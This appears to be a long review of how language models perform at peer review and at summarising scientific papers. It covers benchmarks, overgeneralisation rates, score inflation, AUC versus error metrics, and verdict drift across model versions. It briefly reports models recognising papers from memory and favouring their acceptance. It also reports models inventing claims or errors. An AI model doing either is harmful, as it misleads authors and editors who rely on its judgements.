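In MMReview, GPT-4o's error on the overall score fell from 3.70 to 1.65 when it received the human reviews instead of the paper. The reviews contain the opinions of the people whose scores the model has to predict, which is a simpler explanation for the drop than Gao and colleagues' view that better reasoning produces better scores. When models had to work through the steps of a review themselves, the average error barely changed for the largest models (from 3.48 to 3.45) and rose in two of the four size groups.

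A later benchmark separates the two kinds of help. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Decisions*, had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions, and then decide whether to accept the paper. They ran the full test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with papers from three collections. They varied what the model could see when it decided:

| Information for the decision | PeerRead | NLPeer ARR-22 | OpenReview-ICLR |
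|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 0.235 | 0.347 | 0.281 |
| Model's own review only | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.556 |
| Paper and model's own review | 0.238 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Human review only | 0.649 | 0.683 | 0.715 |

The numbers are macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for acceptances and rejections. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For acceptances, precision is the share of the model's "accept" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of accepted papers that the model marked "accept".

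The scores in the first row are almost exactly what a model would get by accepting every paper. Its verdicts on the ICLR papers were right 39.0% of the time. If it accepted them all, its precision on acceptances would be 0.390 and its recall 1, for an F1 of 0.561. Its F1 on rejections would be 0, so the average would be 0.281, as in the table. The same is true of the other two collections.

Adding the model's own critique to the paper made almost no difference. The model still accepted papers after listing their weaknesses. A model judge rated how well the reviews supported the decisions at 1.3 to 1.4 out of 5. GPT-4.1 was equally lenient when it saw only the paper, and its macro-F1 on PeerRead rose from 0.245 to 0.674 with the human reviews.

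The same study shows how the choice of measure can create a very large gap between tasks. Qwen's summaries scored 0.87 to 0.89 out of 1 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, while its critiques scored 0.001 to 0.004 on matching the weaknesses humans had raised. But a match required similar wording, so a paraphrase of a human's point would usually not have counted. When Liang and colleagues matched points by meaning, GPT-4's overlapped far more with human reviewers'. Yuan and colleagues warn that the low scores do not make the critiques invalid.

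### Coarse and fine versions of one judgement

Models can also do well on an easy version of a judgement and badly on a harder one. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used H1 Connect, a website where experts recommend published biomedical articles. In the coarse task, models had to distinguish articles with at least three recommendations from articles with none. In the fine task, every article had exactly one recommendation, and models had to predict whether the expert had rated it good, very good or exceptional. The models saw only abstracts in the fine task and similarly limited text in the coarse one.

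| Method | Coarse task | Fine task |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, best prompt | 71.9% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 84.0% | 46.3% |

Fine-tuning means further training on examples, here thousands of articles with the experts' verdicts. Having three possible answers instead of two explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Compared with always giving the most common answer, the fine-tuned model made 66% fewer errors in the coarse task and 18% fewer in the fine task. GPT-5 made 40% and 9% fewer.

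A judge with a single ability can produce results like these. Suppose its scores for equally good papers are normally distributed around the right value, with a standard deviation of one point. If two groups of papers differ in quality by *d* points, the chance that it scores a paper from the better group above one from the worse group is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 92% for a gap of two points and 64% for a gap of half a point. The coarse task widened the gap by leaving out articles with one or two recommendations, while the fine task included only articles that an expert had already singled out.

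The labels in the fine task may also be less reliable. Only one expert rated each article, so we can't know how often a second expert would have agreed. The difference between very good and exceptional may depend on methods that an abstract barely describes. Wu and colleagues suggest that either the abstracts or the models could be responsible, and their experiment can't separate the two.

They also had models write comments like the experts'. GPT-5 did better than the other prompted models on the ratings, but its comments overlapped least with the experts' wording, with a ROUGE-L of at most 0.134, against 0.200 for Llama 3.3-70B. Llama's ratings were close to guessing, so its comments probably overlapped more because their style was closer to the experts', not because they showed much more insight.

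The problem with fine distinctions also appears in 2026 models that read whole papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used equal numbers of rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for talks, a more selective category. These are the median scores:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
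| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair, though, because each model gave one score per paper and could use only even numbers from 0 to 10, whereas averaging several reviewers' scores allows finer steps. The conference also had the human scores when it chose the talks.

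*Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared automatic review systems. On ICLR 2025 papers, one system matched human scores better overall, but another matched them better among papers with the same decision. A single overall correlation would not have shown the second system's advantage.

### Which differences recur

The gap between coarse and fine judgements has the best support, because it appears in different fields and in models from 2026. Predicting a decision from human reviews is also consistently easier than predicting it from the paper, but that is weak evidence about a model's ability to review.

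The gap between summaries and criticism appears in many models, but the evidence is older, and nearly all of it judges models by how closely their output matches human reviews. None of these tests compares the two tasks in a frontier model from 2026. King and Worthington found that former editors preferred Claude Opus 4.8's reviews to those of human experts, which suggests that the gap may have shrunk, or that similarity to human reviews was a poor way to measure it.

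Leniency depends much more on the model and the test. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct accepted nearly everything, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave rejected papers a median score of 6. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers the same median score as human reviewers did, and were stricter than humans on the papers chosen for talks.

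## Testing summaries

Summarising looks like the safest task to give a model, because the paper contains nearly everything a good summary needs. Tests so far mostly support this, but many of them measured how closely summaries resembled human-written text, and a summary can score well on that measure and still be wrong. People also often read a summary instead of the paper, so they cannot catch its mistakes.

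### Checking claim by claim

The most direct test is to check each claim in a summary against the paper. Take the second nap study, whose authors drew lots, and suppose that this is its abstract:

> We drew lots to assign 60 students to a nap or quiet reading after they learned 60 Swahili words. The next day, the nap group remembered more words than the reading group (33 against 30). A week later, the groups did not differ significantly.

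A model summarises the paper in three sentences, with one claim in each:

| Claim in the summary | Evidence in the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who napped remembered more Swahili words the next day than students who read. | 33 words against 30 | Accurate |
| Napping improves memory. | One group of students, one list of words, and a difference only on the next day | Overgeneralised |
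| Deep sleepers benefited most. | No measurements of sleep depth | Invented |

The tester has to search the whole paper before calling the third claim invented, because authors leave many results out of their abstracts.

Checking claims doesn't reveal omissions, so the tester also lists the paper's main findings and looks for each one in the summary. This summary leaves out the result after a week, which matters a great deal for judging whether naps help people learn Swahili. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses both checks on conclusions about medical evidence. Factual precision is the share of the model's claims that a trusted text supports, and factual recall is the share of the facts in a reference conclusion that the model's text includes. The nap summary has a precision of one third and a recall of one half, because it reports one of the two main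 findings.

A summary can do well on both and still mislead. It may keep a finding but omit a qualification, such as who took part, how long the effect lasted or how sure the authors were. It may also get the emphasis wrong. If the authors wanted to know whether naps have lasting benefits, the result after a week is their main finding, and a summary shouldn't mention it only in a final clause.

A claim in a summary may be true even if the paper doesn't contain it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared models' summaries with human ones on five collections of texts, one of which pairs research papers with news articles about them. When the researchers checked claims only against the papers, the human-written articles scored below the models' average. Their scores rose when the check included outside sources, because journalists add background that the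 paper lacks. A tester should therefore record whether an added claim is false or merely comes from another source.

### Similarity to the authors' abstract

Checking claims takes time, so many tests compare the summary with the paper's abstract instead. Scoring by word overlap penalises fair paraphrases and can reward a summary for leaving out an important result. Two more summaries of the nap study illustrate both problems. One copies the first two sentences of the abstract and drops the third. The other reads: "Students who napped recalled slightly more vocabulary after one night, but no clear advantage remained after seven days." On ROUGE-L, which measures shared word order, the copy scores 0.89 and the paraphrase 0.06, even though only the paraphrase includes the result that limits the finding.

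*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) uses similarity to a reference text as a proxy for whether a summary is free of invented content.

A paper's abstract may itself overstate the findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study covered only one model and a small set of journals, but it gives a reason to check summaries against the full paper.

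In *AcademicEval*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle different amounts of abstraction. They removed one section from a paper, asked a model to write it, and compared the result with the original section. The last column shows roughly how many times longer the model's input was than the text it had to produce.

| Section to write | Main input | Ratio of input to output |
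|---|---|---|
| Title | Body and abstract | 587 |
| Abstract | Title and body, without the conclusion | 35 |
| Introduction | Title, abstract and rest of the body | 6 |
| Related work | Title, abstract, rest of the body, and abstracts of cited papers | 34 |

The benchmark uses recent papers and adds new ones over time, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do poorly across these levels of abstraction and often do worse as the input gets longer.

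However, the ratio is only a rough guide to difficulty. A title is by far the shortest output, but the model can write it from the abstract alone. An introduction needs little compression, but the model has to reconstruct material that the researchers removed. Writing an abstract is closest to ordinary summarising, and the two kinds of scoring disagreed on this task. Systems that first pick out relevant passages and give the model only those often scored higher on word-based measures. A model judge, which rated factuality and style among other things, did not always score these systems higher for titles and abstracts, though it did for related work.

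### Conclusions broader than the paper's

The largest study of a specific error in scientific summaries is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. Two researchers then marked whether each original and each summary contained a broad conclusion, which could take three forms:

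- a generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no word like "many" or "75%"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something.

A summary overgeneralised if it had a broad conclusion and the original did not. The table gives the percentage of texts with broad conclusions for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

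| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation worse in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The wording of a prompt can also encourage overgeneralisation. The prompt in *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* instructs models to preserve "essential context and nuance" but also to avoid "unnecessary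 qualifiers", without specifying which qualifiers are necessary.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That is true of LLaMA and Claude, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and with the simple prompt DeepSeek did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude, because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference only just missed statistical significance. It's safer to say that Claude overgeneralised less than most of its competitors.

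The harm these errors do is harder to judge. In one serious case, LLaMA 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, where the trial had found that two weekly doses controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. In a much milder case, a paper reported that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and GPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The study counts both as overgeneralisations. Its detailed figures for the four older models show, under every prompt, the same number of overgeneralised summaries as summaries that moved from past to present tense. The headline rates therefore probably include many changes of tense that most readers would consider harmless.

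Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A parent who asks what a study means for their child wants some generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, but they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the authors' claims. Even then, readers may disagree about what a sentence means, since *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and models interpret generic statements differently.

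Human writers overgeneralise too, so it matters how the models compare with them. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee used summaries by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The study's abstract describes the models as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise, which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

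ChatGPT-4 outperformed a different group of human writers on factual accuracy in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, which compared its summaries of 204 studies with the original plain-language summaries. One rater gave full marks for factual accuracy to 82% of ChatGPT-4's summaries and 71% of the originals. A second rater gave full marks to 79% and 62%, respectively. These results don't contradict the other study, since a rater looking for factual errors might not object to a change of tense.

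### Results for models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's count on models from 2026, so it's unclear whether current models overgeneralise as often. The best recent evidence is about faithfulness more broadly. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models between March and May 2026. Three people rated each summary on a five-point scale, with the source document in front of them but without knowing who or what had written the summary.

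The raters preferred the human summaries overall, ranking them above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than humans on coherence. The models' good writing can make the content seem more reliable than it is to someone who has only the summary.

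These averages cover five collections, including Chinese novels and European law, and only two are scientific. One of these consists of news articles about papers and the other of abstracts based on recorded talks, so neither tests quite the same task as summarising a paper for a researcher. The results show that good human writers still had an advantage in the spring of 2026, but not how many errors a typical summary of a paper contains.

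Models do better when tests ask them questions about papers instead of asking for summaries. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. Their longer answers contained most of the key points from three experts' combined answers, and overlapped with individual experts' answers about as much as the experts' answers overlapped with each other. Overall, the evidence suggests that recent models usually report a paper's main points correctly, and that the remaining risk is mostly that they misstate the scope or certainty of findings or leave something out.

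### Figures and tables

Many papers present their most important results in figures, and a summary based on the text alone can miss them. There is little direct evidence on how well models read figures. The Cornell Daily Sun's *'AI is, at its heart and best, a tool'* describes a study in which 12 physicists graded six systems on 67 questions about superconductors, without knowing which system had written each answer. The systems handled text well but struggled with graphs. They included older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so the result may not hold for current ones.

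Some signs suggest that newer systems have trouble with numbers. The AI reviewer at AAAI-26 misread some tables. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, a human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both found one of these, a miscalculated percentage, and the other models found none. Three models found errors that the human had missed, but two models also reported errors that were invented or distorted.

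*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that experts testing models on papers in their own field compared the answers with the papers and concentrated on numbers, figures, tables and mathematics. A good test summary would therefore have to include at least one result that appears only in a figure or table.

### Errors that only a reader of the paper would notice

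Readers can spot some faults in a summary without seeing the paper. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries varied greatly in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts. Writers on the press team of the journal *Science* got so tired of seeing the word "groundbreaking" that they told ChatGPT Plus to stop using it.

The team spent about a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write the summaries it sends to reporters. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, said in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the test covered around 64 papers and that average ratings were between 2 and 3 out of 5. In her view, the model could "transcribe" a study but not "translate" it: it restated the findings without explaining how they fitted into earlier research. It did better on review articles, in which a human author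 had already explained those connections.

The writers compared the model's summaries with their own and knew which was which, so their low ratings may partly reflect pride in their work. But Eisenstadt had a good reason for choosing them. As she explained in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, someone who hadn't read the paper would not notice if a summary left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice.

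Her most worrying example was a headline announcing that childhood obesity increases the risk of schizophrenia. The study had found only a correlation, which disappeared in adulthood. The headline looks plausible, and Eisenstadt said an editor would have to check the paper's methods to catch the error. The test ran mostly in 2024, before models that reason at length were available, so it's better evidence about how such errors escape notice than about how often they occur now.

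Subject expertise helps less than one might expect. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists rated four summaries of the research on each of ten clinical questions, one by a colleague and three by models. The specialists' summaries averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, and those by Anthropic's Sonnet averaged 9.12. The raters still preferred the human summaries, praising their references, clinical detail and synthesis. They identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each summary covered many papers, and the models worked from abstracts, which may partly explain why their summaries had less detail.

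Readers from outside a field are even less likely to notice a loss of precision, because less precise text can be more pleasant to read. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various sciences found a model's simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model sometimes replaced exact technical terms, such as "NP-hard" from computer science, with vaguer phrases.

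Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools should report how much information a summary leaves out and how easily a reader can recover it. For the nap study, a note that the summary omits the one-week result and a link to the passage would be enough to send a careful reader back to the paper.

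## Testing whether scores and rankings follow quality

Researchers test scoring by giving a model papers of different quality, without revealing what happened to them, and comparing its scores with human scores, conference decisions or later citations. In most of these tests, models are better at ranking papers than at scoring them. A model may give nearly every paper the same score but still produce a reasonable ranking if asked to rank the papers instead.

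### Choosing papers and hiding their outcomes

The mix of papers in a test can double or halve the measured correlation between a model's ratings and human scores. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini rate ICLR 2025 submissions from their titles and abstracts. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.422 with human scores on 232 papers spread fairly evenly from very bad to very good. The correlation fell to 0.204 on all 11,513 submissions, largely because most real submissions are close to the borderline. An even sample is useful for testing whether a model can tell weak papers from strong ones at all, but a conference deciding how much the model would help needs the result from the full set.

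Deleting the authors' names isn't enough to hide whether a paper was accepted. The final version of an accepted paper looks different from a submission, so a model could learn to recognise the layout instead of the quality. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) left ICLR 2024 out of *PaperScorer* because they could get its accepted papers only in final form.

Models may also remember a paper. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, showed Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026. It recognised 28 and named the first author of 27, all correctly. The older Claude Opus 4.6 claimed in its reviews to recognise 11 ICLR 2026 papers and favoured accepting all of them, including three that the conference had rejected. Its verdicts on similar papers suggest that it would normally have favoured accepting about five of the 11. However, Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 predicted decisions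 no better for papers it recognised than for others.

Papers still awaiting a decision are the safest to use, but they have no citations yet. By the time a paper has enough citations for the count to be informative, it may well be in the training data of every current model.

### Why the measures disagree

Take the five papers from the earlier example, with human scores of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, of which the conference accepted the first two. Suppose that three models score them:

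| Paper | Human score | Decision | Generous model | Constant model | Scrambled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Accept | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| B | 7 | Accept | 9.2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| C | 6 | Reject | 9.0 | 5.5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | Reject | 8.8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| E | 2 | Reject | 8.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| **Average error** | | | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| **Rank correlation** | | | 1.0 | Undefined | 0.5 |
| **AUC** | | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

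The generous model scores every paper too high and has the worst average error, but it ranks them perfectly, so a conference could use it by accepting only papers scored above 9.1. The constant model has a much smaller error because 5.5 is near the middle of the human scores, but it gives every paper the same score, so no cut-off could separate good papers from bad ones. The scrambled model has the smallest error. It also has a perfect AUC even though it ranks the worst paper third, because ordering mistakes among the rejected papers don't affect AUC.

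Average error matters when someone will take a score at face value, such as an author told that a draft is worth 8 out of 10, but choosing papers from a pile depends on how the scores rank them.

In practice, too, a prompt can bring a model's scores closer to the human scale without much improving its judgement of which papers are better. Guo cites an experiment in which Qin and colleagues added a conference's guidance for area chairs to the prompt. The average gap between the model's scores and human ones fell from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

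A model can also rank papers fairly well but give inaccurate accept-or-reject verdicts because its cut-off is poor. Konan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 as an agent that could open a paper's text and page images, on a set in which half the papers had been successful. It accepted only 10% of the papers, so its verdicts were right 55.3% of the time, but its ratings had an AUC of 0.667.

### Scores that are too high

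*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) reports some of the most inflated scores. Nine models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, scored full papers from the public review site OpenReview. Their averages ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, while human medians were mostly between 3 and 7. The models were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated from 0 to 3, compared with 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated from 7 to 10.

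Akella and colleagues interpret this as reasonable accuracy on good papers and a reluctance to criticise bad ones. But a model that gave every paper an 8 would produce nearly the same pattern, with errors of at least 5 points on the worst papers and a point or less on most of the best. The small errors on the best papers are therefore not evidence that the models recognised good work.

Five of the nine models judged 26,391 papers from their titles, keywords and abstracts, and their scores correlated only weakly with human scores, with rank correlations between 0.001 and 0.153. All nine reported high confidence, at 8 to 9 out of 10, whether or not they were close to the human score. Akella and colleagues found stronger correlations with later citations than with reviewers' scores, and suggest using such models for a first screening. That would be risky if the aim were to catch weak papers,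 because the models made their largest errors on those.

Many older and smaller models inflate scores, but several of the newest ones are stricter than human reviewers.

### Ratings and percentiles from the same review

Guo's study is the most informative recent test because it covers twenty models released in 2026 and collects two kinds of rating from each. In November 2026, before ICLR 2027 had made its decisions, the models reviewed 24 submissions to the conference. They used the official form, on which 1 is a clear rejection, 2 a weak rejection, 3 a weak acceptance and 4 a clear acceptance. Guo then asked each model for each paper's percentile among all ICLR 2027 submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest.

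These percentiles are the models' own estimates. Nobody calculated them by ranking the papers, and the models didn't see the other submissions.

The ratings were nearly useless for some models because they hardly varied. Of 475 model reviews, 473 gave a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2.

Guo tested how this affects the ability to tell stronger papers from weaker ones, using 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known outcomes. These ranged from papers chosen for talks to clear rejections and withdrawals, and Guo excluded any that a model recognised. The 95% intervals show the range of gains that fit the data reasonably well.

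| Model | AUC by rating | AUC by percentile | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.30) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.84 | 0.92 | – |

The two GPT models gave almost everything a 2. This produced mostly ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The percentiles break these ties, but a tester who had collected only ratings would have concluded that the models were guessing.

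A model's rating and percentile seem to express one judgement on different scales. For each of twelve models Guo examined, a single percentile cut-off separated all the papers rated 2 from all those rated 3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the cut-off was about the 60th percentile. Gemini's ratings were informative by themselves, so not every model has this problem. Forty papers are too few to rank the three models with much confidence.

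Guo also collected reviews of 24 papers that had won awards at major conferences. With the papers it recognised excluded, GPT-6.1 Sol gave them a median percentile of 56.5, the same as for ordinary ICLR submissions. GPT-6 Astra gave the award papers 59 and the ordinary submissions 58. Gemini 4 Argon did much better, giving them 77 and 58. A model that can partly predict acceptance can therefore still fail to notice outstanding work, although the award papers came from several fields and may not be directly comparable with the ICLR submissions.

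### Comparison with a single human reviewer

Guo also tested whether a model agrees with human reviewers as well as another human does, using a second batch of ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews each. For each submission, Guo picked one reviewer at random and averaged the other two reviewers' ratings to get a reference. Guo then calculated how well the chosen reviewers' ratings and the model's percentiles each correlated with that reference.

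| Model | Papers | Model | Single human | Difference (95% interval) | Difference with four-level percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.42) | 0.22 (0.02 to 0.42) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.18 (−0.03 to 0.38) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.36) | 0.20 (−0.00 to 0.39) |

The differences are medians over many random draws, so they don't always equal the gap between the two columns before them. In the last column, Guo grouped the percentiles into four levels, used as often as humans use the four ratings, and the models still lead. Their lead is therefore not just a result of percentiles having 101 possible values and human ratings only four.

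All three models did better than the human reviewer in the best estimates, but nearly all the intervals barely include zero, so the data are consistent with both a large advantage for the models and none. It would still be surprising if any of the three were much worse than a single reviewer at this task.

Matching a single reviewer is also a weak test. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Huang and Zhou calculated a similar measure for ICLR 2025 and got 0.445, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4o-mini. Human agreement may have been lower in the 2027 data because ICLR used a coarser scale that year and because Guo collected the first reviews one day after their release. Newer models have probably improved, but they went from trailing humans to leading them partly because the human benchmark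 was weaker.

### Verdicts that change with the model version

A conference that uses a model's ratings has to decide which ones count as favourable, and that decision may not survive the next release. These are Guo's results for five successive versions of Claude Opus on the main sample, where human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews:

| Version | Released in 2026 | Papers rated 3 or 4 | Correlation of percentiles with human average |
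|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 0.45 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 0.51 |
| Opus 5 | July | 17% | 0.52 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 0.43 |

Within seven months, Opus went from accepting most papers to rejecting most of them, though how well its ranking of the papers agreed with human rankings hardly changed. Guo confirmed the drop on 183 randomly chosen submissions. The share given a favourable verdict fell from 62% under Opus 4.6 to 10% under Opus 5.5, a difference of 52 points (95% interval 45 to 58). The verdict got worse for 95 papers and better for none. Between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the share fell by 53 points (40 to 65) on 60 submissions. OpenAI's models were strict throughout, with favourable verdicts for 0% to 29% of submissions.

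Telling the models how many papers ICLR accepts didn't help. When the prompt asked for a score of 3 or 4 for roughly the top 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 gave those scores to 92% of papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%. A model that sees one paper at a time can't keep track of how many high scores it has already given.

Much of the change comes from the critiques the versions write before they score. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had each version give ratings based on the critiques alone, without seeing the papers. Both versions gave favourable ratings less often when using Opus 5.5's critiques than when using Opus 4.6's, by an average of 35 percentage points. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, Opus 5.5's contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in Opus 4.6's, and a longer list of weaknesses leads to a lower rating.

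One remedy is to ignore the ratings and take each version's top 30% by percentile. With this rule, the two Opus versions gave the same verdict on 46.5 of 56 papers on average (the half comes from breaking ties at random), compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. But the rule didn't detectably bring them closer to human reviewers. Guo has registered further tests against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

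### What predicting acceptance shows

Konan and colleagues trained a small model, PaperScorer, specifically to predict acceptance decisions. It estimates the probability of acceptance from images of a paper's pages. They used about 25,000 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, and tested it on unseen papers from 2025 and 2026. In a direct comparison on ICLR papers, PaperScorer had an AUC of 0.759 and GPT-5.5 had 0.693, a difference of 0.066 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.098). In the paper's main results, the AUCs were 0.736 and 0.692.

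A model can predict acceptance without judging the research. Konan and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to features that a program can count, such as a paper's length and its numbers of references and figures. It correctly predicted the decisions on 61.1% of ICLR papers, compared with 68.3% for PaperScorer and 63% to 64% for GPT-5.5. Random guessing would get 50%, so these counts alone were enough to achieve most of GPT-5.5's advantage over guessing. A longer paper may contain more experiments, but authors could also add pages without improving the work.

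PaperScorer also seems to judge papers partly by their appearance. When Konan and colleagues shrank about ten pages into a single image, the untrained version of the model could read only around 30% of the text, down from 80%. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. The remaining text might still contain enough information, so this isn't proof, and they call the idea a conjecture.

PaperScorer may also have used signs of how the review process was going as a shortcut. The ICLR files were the latest anonymous versions, which authors had often revised in response to reviews, sometimes in coloured text. A model scoring a newly submitted paper would not have these signs.

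PaperScorer was most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very low or very high. On papers with middling ratings, where a conference would most want help, its accuracy was close to chance, as was that of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of its "accept" verdicts would also be wrong in ordinary use, because most submissions are rejected. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, 47% of its "accept" verdicts and 82% of its "reject" verdicts would be correct.

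Even a perfect predictor of the conference's decisions would reproduce its mistakes. Citations offer a partial outside check. For 678 papers from ICLR 2025, PaperScorer's estimates had a correlation of about 0.25 with later citations, and human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.26, so both were similarly weak predictors of citations.

### Averaging repeated scores

The largest tests outside computer science use the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. In the 2021 round, experts gave each article one to four stars, but the organisers deleted the individual scores and published only departmental results. Researchers therefore assign every article its department's average. If 90% of a department's work had four stars and 10% had three, each of its articles gets a score of 3.9.

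This substitute makes correlations look weaker than they are, since a department's best and worst articles get the same value. It could also mislead if a model happened to give higher scores for a strong department's writing style or methods. It is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how good any of them is.

In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, Thelwall (2025) compared three models on 104,187 articles, using only their titles and abstracts. The average rank correlations were 0.285 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.252 for ChatGPT-4o-mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that can run on a university's own computers. Gemma's average score was 2.66 stars, below the REF's 3.10, whereas ChatGPT-4o's was 3.22. The models with the lowest and highest average scores had fairly similar correlations, so here too a model's average score was a poor guide to how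 well it ranked the articles.

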